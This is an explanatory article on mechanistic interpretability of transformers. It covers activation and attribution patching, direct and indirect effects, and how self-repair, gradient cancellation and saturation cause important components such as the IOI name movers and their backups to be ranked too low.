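# Detecting self-repair and gradient cancellation when locating circuits in neural networks

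## How components are ranked, and three ways a ranking can miss one

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of their work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and the connections between them that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as naming the country a city is in. To find one, researchers usually start by altering each component of the model in turn, measuring how much the output changes, and ranking the components by the size of their effects. This takes too many runs in a large model, so they often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Both methods can rank an important component near the bottom of the list, so that researchers overlook it.

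### The transformer as a sum

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2) for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after the last layer the stream at any position is a plain sum:

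final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A fixed matrix then converts the sum at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head carries information from one position to another. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. The head compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to get attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a curved function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.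 In many models the function is GELU, which is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves clearly positive ones almost unchanged.

A step called LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the logits. This complicates the sum a little, because a given contribution counts for less when the rest of the stream is large.

The researcher chooses what counts as one component. It can be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or one head's query vector at one token position. Finer components locate a behaviour more exactly, but there are far more of them.

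### Activation patching

The most common task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model and task, presumably because some third word can outrank both names.

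To find out which components produce "Mary", the researcher needs a second prompt that differs in one key respect, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "John". The sentence under study is the clean prompt and the other one the contrasting prompt (many papers say "corrupted"). Activation patching then takes three runs. The researcher runs the contrasting prompt and stores its activations, runs the clean prompt and records the output, and finally runs the clean prompt again while overwriting one component with its stored value. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study from Google DeepMind, slightly simplified, the effect of component n is

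I(n) = L(M(x; n ← n(x′))) − L(M(x))

where M is the model, x the clean prompt, x′ the contrasting prompt, n(x′) the component's value on the contrasting prompt, and L a number that summarises the output. The ranking goes by the size of I(n), whatever its sign, after averaging over prompt pairs where there are several.

Since the two prompts are nearly identical, a head that only detects that the text is English has nearly the same value on both, and patching it changes almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the method over simple deletion for this reason. But the ranking then depends on what differs between the prompts, so the choice of prompts alone can cause it to miss a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, altered the second mention of the subject in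 IOI sentences and missed most of the three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead altered the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three.

The choice of L also matters. The two common measures are the logit difference (here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") and the log probability of the right token. The logit difference is close to linear in the final stream, and it is unaffected by a component that raises the logit of every name equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, but warn that it can improve just because a patch has lowered the logit of the wrong answer. The log probability stops rising once the right token is far more likely than the others. Kramár and colleagues still chose it, because the logit difference depends on which wrong answer one picks, and several continuations may be plausible.

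Plain probability is riskier than either. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, which patched clean values into the contrasting run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before the patch, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head that works against the right answer scored −0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads, but it did stand out when scored by logit difference.

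Patching belongs to a family of interventions that researchers call ablations, which differ in what they put in the component's place:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of prompts. It removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, one template at a time, so that the grammar survived and the information about who was who did not.
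- Resample ablation substitutes the value on another input. I(n) as defined above is of this kind.

An activation of exactly zero, or exactly the average, may never occur in a real run. Zhang and Nanda caution that feeding a model unfamiliar values can break its internal workings and give misleading results. They had evidence of this for a different technique, adding random noise to the input. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name, but with noise added they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

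The direction of the intervention also matters. I(n) inserts a contrasting value into the clean run and measures what breaks, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising inserts a clean value into the contrasting run and measures what comes back. Suppose a component C works if A or B works. Noising A or B alone does nothing, since the other still carries the signal, so noising finds only C. Denoising finds all three. If C instead needs both A and B, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C.

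### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires one run of the model per component and per prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, when each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate component. Running a model of that size 2.7 billion times to study one prompt pair is impractical.

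Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient computation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, set out the method for interpretability, and Kramár and colleagues point to earlier work on pruning networks that used similar formulas. The derivation takes a few lines. Fix a component n and let f(a) be the value of L on the clean prompt when n has the value a. Inserting the component's own clean value changes nothing, so f(n(x)) = L(M(x)), and therefore

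I(n) = f(n(x′)) − f(n(x))

A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value n(x) gives

f(n(x′)) ≈ f(n(x)) + (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken at the clean run. The first terms cancel and leave the estimate

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

This is the distance the activation moves, multiplied by the slope of the output at the starting point. The saving comes from the slope. Every component's gradient belongs to the same unaltered run on the clean prompt, and a single backward pass, the procedure that also trains networks, yields all of them together. Two forward passes supply the activations, and what remains is multiplication and addition. (Nanda's own derivation runs in the denoising direction, with the gradient taken on the contrasting prompt. The algebra is the same.)

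Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and a 100-token prompt, the speed-up is about 30,000 times, from 120,000 forward passes to the equivalent of roughly four. He concedes the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch coarse components first and split up only the ones that matter.

The estimate is accurate when f is nearly linear between the two values. Nanda tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small and found that it agreed well with activation patching for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys and values, and for most layer outputs, but poorly for the first MLP layer and for the entire residual stream at a position. LayerNorm explains part of that failure. Because it rescales the stream, lengthening the stream along its own direction has no effect to first order, and the gradient assigns nothing to that part of a change. The estimate therefore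 misses little for a small contribution, which points mostly in other directions, but can miss a lot when a patch replaces the whole stream.

A component may push the output up on one prompt pair and down on another, so averaging its estimated effects over many pairs can give a value near zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates.

Researchers usually check the estimated ranking by going down it from the top and measuring each component's true effect with activation patching, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. This makes false negatives the errors that matter most. If the estimate ranks an unimportant component near the top, one extra run reveals the mistake, but an important component near the bottom is missed unless the researcher verifies everything above it, which the estimate was meant to avoid.

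### Total, direct and indirect effects

Explaining why false negatives arise requires separating the routes by which a component affects the output. The vocabulary comes from epidemiology and statistics, where mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed separating direct from indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) gave the version that most people now use. According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019), Robins and Greenland used the terms "pure" and "total" for what Pearl called "natural" effects, and Pearl's term became the popular one. Activation patching applies the same idea by setting an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input, as *PatchLens* (2026)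 describes.

In a transformer the treatment is the change in component n from its clean value a to its contrasting value a′, and the intermediate variables are the outputs of all later components. Write Y(a, Z(b)) for the value of L when n itself contributes a to the final sum and the later components produce what they would have produced had n been b. Then

total effect = Y(a′, Z(a′)) − Y(a, Z(a))

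direct effect = Y(a′, Z(a)) − Y(a, Z(a))

indirect effect = Y(a′, Z(a′)) − Y(a′, Z(a))

The total effect is I(n). To measure the direct effect, the researcher patches n but freezes every later component at its clean output, so the change reaches the logits only through the sum. The indirect effect is what later components add when they are free to respond, so the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total.

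Pearl defines the indirect effect by keeping n at its clean value and changing only the later components, Y(a, Z(a′)) − Y(a, Z(a)). He shows that the simple sum then holds in linear models but not in general. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the version above because the simple sum always holds for it. For transformers the difference is usually minor. If L is the logit difference and LayerNorm's scaling stays fixed, the output is a weighted sum of contributions, and the two definitions give the same value even if the later components are nonlinear.

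Wang and colleagues define direct effects differently. They measured them with a technique they call path patching, and they count a route through later MLP layers as direct, so only other attention heads are intermediaries. Figures for "direct effect" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Natural effects are hard to measure in patients. According to Pearl, Robins and Greenland observed that one would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment. But a researcher can run a network on the same prompt as often as necessary and freeze any part of it.

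Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In an example Pearl takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. The total effect can be much smaller than either effect alone. The same thing happens in a transformer when a later component takes an earlier one's output as input and adds something that opposes it.

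### Self-repair, cancellation and saturation

Three different faults can lower an important component's rank, and discussions often conflate them. The hypothetical components below are listed with their effects on the logit difference, and all receive the same gradient estimate.

| Failure | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect by activation patching | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
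| Self-repair | −3.00 | +2.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cancellation | −3.00 | +2.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Saturation | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

In the cancellation case, the component has a moderate effect, but the estimate is only a tenth of it. The gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the indirect part by 18%, at +2.95. That error would matter little if the two parts had the same sign. Here they have opposite signs, and the indirect part is five times the size of the total, so an 18% error in the indirect part becomes a 90% error in the total. Kramár and colleagues trace the initial error to curved functions such as GELU and softmax, and observe that the estimate can be orders of magnitude too small. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time so that the two parts no longer offset each other.

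Saturation can make an estimate too small even when there are no opposing effects. If an activation lies where a function is nearly flat, the estimate is close to zero, even if the patch would move the activation well out of the flat region. Suppose that patching a head moves the input of a later neuron from −4 to 2. Through GELU, the neuron's output rises by about 1.95. The slope at −4 is about −0.0005, so a first-order estimate predicts a change of −0.003, which is several hundred times too small and in the wrong direction. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 cause the same problem. If the activation instead starts on a slope and the patch moves it into a flat region, the estimate is too large. This produces a false positive, which is therefore easy to catch.

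Activation patching avoids both cancellation and saturation because it runs the altered model and uses no gradient. In the table, it gives −0.50 for each. The only difficulty is that someone has to choose the component to patch, and its low gradient estimate is a reason not to choose it.

In self-repair, a component contributes heavily in the intact model, but when the researcher patches it, later components compensate and the output hardly changes. The estimate of −0.05 is accurate, and patching the component again would give the same result. The best-known example is in the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over when the name movers fail. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to a case where either A or B is enough. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so the original component's measured effect tends to shrink but not disappear.

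How much self-repair appears can depend on the ablation. Nanda notes that a later head may compensate in response to some signal that an earlier head has failed, and that patching in a value from another real prompt might happen to preserve the signal that the earlier head is working. In that case the later head doesn't compensate and the patch's effect is visible, but this isn't guaranteed.

Whether a self-repaired component counts as a false negative depends on what the ranking is for. A total effect near zero correctly indicates that the model can do without the component, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which components contributed to the intact model's output. Kramár and colleagues use the effect measured by activation patching as their ground truth, so their error rates leave self-repair out. They acknowledge that in the worst case this hides additional false negatives,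 but they doubt that it matters much, since a researcher who cares about direct effects can calculate them for every component with little compute. However, a ranking by direct effect would miss components at any position before the last, and components that matter only because later components use their output, since neither kind has a direct effect.

Attribution patching, which uses the gradient, can even do better than exact activation patching when a backup head compensates for a patched component. Nanda points out that the backup head's response is strongly nonlinear, so the head may offset the damage from the full patch but not from a small change at the starting value, where the gradient is measured. Attribution patching would then rank the component high, although activation patching gives an effect near zero. He suggests this as an explanation for an anomaly in the IOI circuit, but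 it holds only if the response curve has this shape.

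## How self-repair was found in language models

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether their circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task was missing any attention heads. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Three heads, called name movers, carry out the last step. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the model still output the correct name almost as confidently as before.

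### The name movers and their backups

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head at the last position, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the one it made on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head within the layer, both counted from zero) raised the logit difference in favour of the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

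The more one of the three helpful heads attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. To test whether these heads, the name movers, copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name token, multiplied it by the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to, and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

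Earlier heads determine which name gets copied. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, add this information to the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

Several classes contain heads that do much the same job, so the researchers checked whether they had found every name mover. They mean-ablated all three together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model again for heads with direct effects. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had weakened, and head 10.7 now pushed the output towards the correct name.

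From this second search, Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads whose direct effect exceeded 2% and which didn't already belong to another class. They called these heads backup name movers, and they describe the selection criteria as arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like name movers, while the other four attend to "John" at least as much as to "Mary". Later researchers have used this list as the ground truth for testing methods that look for backups, so the arbitrary criteria can affect the results of those tests.

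### How much the backups contribute

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, where Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation and a variety of templates, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. On their prompts the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, or 11%. They also ablated the backups, first alone and then together with the name movers:

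| Heads ablated | Sum of the effects of ablating each head separately | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the eleven heads acted independently, ablating them all would lower the logit difference by about 0.67. It actually falls by 1.9 times as much, whereas the effects of ablating a random set of eleven heads are roughly additive. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 while the name movers are in place, but by 1.02 once they are gone. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time misses this interaction. Name movers score 0.10 on average and backups about 0.05, and both look negligible beside a logit difference of 2.57.

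Gong and colleagues calculated how much each head directly adds to the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". In the intact model, the name movers contributed +2.52, the backups +0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name movers were ablated, the backups contributed +1.68 and the other heads +0.39. The remaining heads therefore made up 2.28 of the lost 2.52. The eight documented backups supplied 1.11 of this and the other heads 1.17, so about half of the repair happened outside the documented backups. Some of the other heads' share probably came from the weakening of the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already seen.

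A head can contribute more after an ablation without the answer depending on it, so Gong and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the backups' response. They ablated the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, which suggests that the backups' response helps preserve the model's preference for "Mary". The drop was only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, but other components may have compensated for them in turn. Even with all eleven heads ablated, the model still preferred "Mary" by about 1.27.

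### The completeness test

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing its performance with the full model's. This test cannot reveal missing backup heads. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the negative name movers, came within 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete.

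Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the researcher ablates K in both and compares what is left:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every choice of K. Suppose C is the smaller circuit and K is the three name movers. Without them, the circuit has no heads left to copy the answer, while the full model still has its backups and loses only 5%. The score is therefore large, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

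A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and finally a search that built a subset K one head at a time to make the score as high as possible. The first two methods showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the full circuit scored low enough to seem complete. The search then found subsets for which the full circuit's score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

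The full circuit therefore fails the hardest test that Wang and colleagues set for it. Adding the backup heads removed the discrepancy they knew about, but the circuit and the model still respond very differently when some other sets of heads are ablated. These sets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what they had in common.

A third criterion, minimality, is meant to keep irrelevant heads out of the circuit. Removing each head must make a difference once some set of other heads has been removed. The backups pass only because the test allows other heads to be removed first. Removing head 11.2, for example, lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95, but only after the name movers and four other backups had been removed.

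### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues did not know whether the compensation went beyond their one task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) reported it in a much larger model on a different task. The team, at Google DeepMind, had set out to automate ablation studies and became interested in how the network changed under repeated ablations. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

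McGrath and colleagues studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, each cut off just before the fact. For example, the right continuation of "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" is "baseball". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token position, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary so that a uniform shift in all logits would not affect the measurement.

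They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first, unembedding, applies the model's final matrix to one layer's output instead of to the whole residual stream. If the last normalisation step keeps the scaling factor from the full run, the result is the layer's direct contribution to each logit. Replacing the layer's output with one from an unrelated prompt brings this contribution close to zero for the token in question, so the direct effect of this ablation is approximately the negative of the original contribution.

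The second measure was the total effect, found by resample ablation. The researchers ran each ablation with values from 15 other prompts and averaged the changes in the top token's logit, because individual replacements gave very different results.

For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss, so something downstream was making up part of the loss. Without this compensation, one would expect the total loss to be at least as large as the direct loss, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output. The two measures correlated poorly except in the last layers, where little of the network remains to respond.

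Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a simple measurement. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the output by only 0.2. Then

self-repair ≈ total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and later components have restored 60% of the loss. The difference is just the indirect effect, which here opposes the direct one. If the output had fallen by 0.7 instead, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda don't count that as self-repair but as downstream breakage, meaning that later components work worse without the head.

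Repair and breakage have opposite signs, so the measurement gives only their net result, and a head that triggers a lot of both could score zero. The measurement also reveals little about components with almost no direct effect, such as the early layers in McGrath and colleagues' study, which had large total effects. If a later component replaced part of what such a layer does for the rest of the network, the total effect would shrink, but there would be no direct loss to compare it with.

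### Which layers compensate

To find where the repair came from, McGrath and colleagues unembedded every later layer twice, once in the intact run and once after the ablation, and added up the changes:

compensation = sum over later layers of (contribution after ablation − contribution before)

In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18. The contribution of attention layer 20 then rose substantially, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers call these layers erasure MLPs.

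Two toy models in the paper show why a gap between direct and total effects cannot distinguish erasure from backup. In both, an early component produces x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. An eraser always adds f = −x. A backup adds nothing while x is intact and adds u when x is missing. In both cases, setting x to zero leaves y unchanged, so the total effect is zero although the direct effect is not. The two differ in the intact run, where the eraser makes a large negative contribution and the backup makes none. A researcher therefore has to examine the later component's output before the ablation as well as how it changes.

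Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Attention layers contributed considerably when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 22 the MLPs accounted for more of the response, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from erasure MLPs. Compensation was never complete on average. McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating compensation to the direct effect, and its slope was below one for every ablated layer after the thirteenth.

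When layer 23 was ablated, the size of its direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The more the layer had been contributing, the more the later layers compensated, and the relationship was nearly linear. This doesn't mean that the later layers restored 92% of the loss.

The experiment also tested Wang and colleagues' suggestion that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, and it still repaired itself. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

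### Which component is responsible

McGrath and colleagues end by asking which layer is responsible for an output when one layer produces an effect in the intact network but others would produce much of it without that layer. They leave the question open, but suggest that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality might help. That work concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, including cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not.

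One answer is that the component that acted in the intact run is responsible. In one version of Halpern's definition, something can count as a cause if removing it would change the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they were. For the IOI circuit, that would mean removing the name movers while holding every other component at its output from the intact run. By Gong and colleagues' figures, the logit difference would then drop from 2.57 to about 0.05, so the name movers would be responsible for nearly all of it.

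On this view, researchers should rank components by direct contribution, at least those that write to the output. The name movers contribute 0.84 each on average, about eight times the estimate from ablating one. But a layer's direct contribution overstates its effect on the final output if a later layer reliably removes part of what it adds, as the erasure MLPs do. McGrath and colleagues say that researchers should take the MLPs' effects into account too.

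That makes the two kinds of compensation different when assigning credit. Erasure happens in the intact run, so it seems right to subtract it from the earlier layer's score, but a backup responds only after the ablation, so subtracting its response seems wrong. Ranking by direct effect subtracts neither, and ranking by total effect subtracts both.

The other answer is that the components that step in are responsible. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion favors this answer, since a circuit without the backups fails it. They argue for the criterion using a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the output. They say an explanation should include both because the model uses both. This is persuasive for that example, but less so for a backup that does nothing until another component fails. The IOI backups fall between these two cases,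 as they contribute 0.57 in the intact model, less than a quarter of what the name movers contribute.

If backups count, no single ranking can be right, because their importance depends on what else is missing. The eight IOI backups have an importance of 0.30 with the name movers present and 1.02 without them, so a ranking would have to state which components had already been removed, and might also have to state how. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention, and observes that most earlier work identified compensating components only after a deletion. Gong and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how responsibility moves when a circuit fails, instead of naming one circuit.

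A ranking used to explain why the model wrote "Mary" may only have to include the name movers, but one used to stop the model from doing the task also has to include the backups, because removing the name movers alone leaves 89% of the logit difference.

The usual practice of ranking heads by total effect suits neither purpose well, since it can put both groups near the bottom. McGrath and colleagues think the ranking still carries some information, because compensation is usually incomplete. But they warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal, so a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

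## What produces self-repair inside the model

Wang and colleagues had found self-repair on one task, and McGrath and colleagues had found it on factual prompts by removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda found that it also happens on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. They traced part of the effect to the LayerNorm step before the logits, which most researchers treat as a technicality.

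### Measuring repair one head at a time

The experiments used models from three families: Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Llama-7B. The text came from The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection also used to train Pythia.

They resample-ablated one head at a time and measured self-repair as before, by subtracting the change in the head's direct contribution from the change in the logit of the actual next token. They calculated the direct contribution with LayerNorm's scaling fixed at its value in the intact run. If the head was lowering the logit of the actual next token, self-repair is negative too.

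A typical head contributes noticeably on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all text would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. In every model they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens.

Surprisingly, even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were repaired. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel on the same input, so no other head or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final LayerNorm could compensate for them.

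### Rescaling by LayerNorm

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, particularly when the head and other components are all predicting the same token. Ablating the head then shortens the stream, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. S therefore falls to S′, and every remaining contribution grows by a factor of S/S′.

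Suppose the right token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5 and everything else 14.5. Ablating the head lowers the scaling factor from 51 to 50, a ratio of 1.02. The other contributions now add up to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. LayerNorm has restored 58% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. In general, for a head with nothing after it but LayerNorm,

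change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

The first term is the repair. It can be large because it scales with the whole logit, while the second scales only with the head's small contribution to it. With a ratio of 1.05, the other contributions in the example would come to 15.2, so ablating a helpful head would raise the logit.

Rushing and Nanda saw this in head 11.10 of Pythia-160M (L11H10 in their paper, but L11H0 in one caption). The head is in the last layer, so LayerNorm is the only possible source of repair. On some tokens where the head helped the right answer, zeroing its output raised that answer's logit.

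LayerNorm also amplifies the wrong tokens' logits, so the amount of repair a researcher sees depends on whether they measure a single logit or a logit difference. A 2% rescaling adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to the average logit difference of 3.56 in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The near-complete repair of the name movers must therefore have come mainly from something other than LayerNorm.

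In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much LayerNorm's rescaling changes the direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 small. They calculated each head's direct effect twice, once with the scaling factor frozen and once with it recomputed after subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. On 1,000 passages of text, the average difference between the two was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect. This figure ignores signs, so it includes cases where the rescaling made the loss worse. They also fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of each scaling factor, which raised its prediction loss slightly and eliminated the discrepancy.

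Whether the rescaling counts as self-repair depends on whether the direct effect is calculated with the LayerNorm factor frozen or recomputed. Rushing and Nanda freeze the factor, so they count any rescaling as repair. If LayerNorm recomputes it, the direct effect of zero-ablating head 11.10 equals the total effect, so there is no self-repair.

For heads in earlier layers, Rushing and Nanda split the repair into three parts:

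self-repair = change in later heads' direct contributions + change in later MLP layers' direct contributions + remainder

They attribute the remainder to LayerNorm, and this is the only part they quantify. The LayerNorm effect averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct contribution across many layers. Elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity whenever repair is incomplete.

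The figure is also unreliable. On some tokens the rescaling was far larger than the head's contribution, so the researchers capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. Capping can make noise look like repair. For example, if LayerNorm restored 60% of the loss on half the tokens and added 60% to it on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%. Rushing and Nanda say the number is a sign that the mechanism exists, not a precise estimate.

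### Neurons that stop erasing

The rest of the repair comes from later components whose output changes. Some of it occurs because the erasure that McGrath and colleagues reported in late MLP layers weakens after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda, who call this weakening anti-erasure, looked for the individual neurons responsible for it.

Researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They took the tokens on which that layer repaired the most and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed that a neuron inside it was lowering the logit.

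A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of head 30.8's direct contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. When researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so they could not remove the repair by disabling a fixed list of neurons.

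Sorting the neurons after measuring their changes also makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change when a head is ablated, while the other 40% shift by small amounts that largely cancel. Because many neurons shift in each direction, the largest positive changes can add up to more than the layer's net repair.

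### Heads that stop suppressing

Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on general text. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

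In the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and push its logit down. Ablating the name movers leaves these heads with much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that about half of the repair came from outside the eight documented backup heads, although the experiments differed in detail.

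The backup heads, by contrast, raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, and they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary".

Most backup heads depend on information in the name movers' output other than the prediction of "Mary", but it is still unclear what that information is. McDougall and colleagues split the change in the name movers' output into the part along the output direction for "Mary" and the remainder, then fed each part separately into the backup heads' queries. Leaving out the "Mary" part made little difference to most backup heads. Researchers therefore can't rely on finding backups just by looking for heads that read the predicted token.

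Negative heads also back each other up. If head 10.7 is ablated, the token it would have suppressed remains strongly predicted, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. This hides the importance of heads that lower a logit, just as the backups hide the importance of heads that raise one.

The published figures for these mechanisms are shares of different quantities, so they can't be added together:

| Mechanism | Ablation | Reported size |
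|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm rescaling | Single heads, several models, ordinary text | About 30% of the head's direct contribution, after capping |
| Anti-erasure by one neuron | Head 30.8 in Llama-7B, ordinary text | At least 10% of the head's direct contribution on over 40% of tokens |
| Less copy suppression | Name movers in GPT-2 small, IOI | 39% of the change in later heads' contributions |

### Why averages over prompts can mislead

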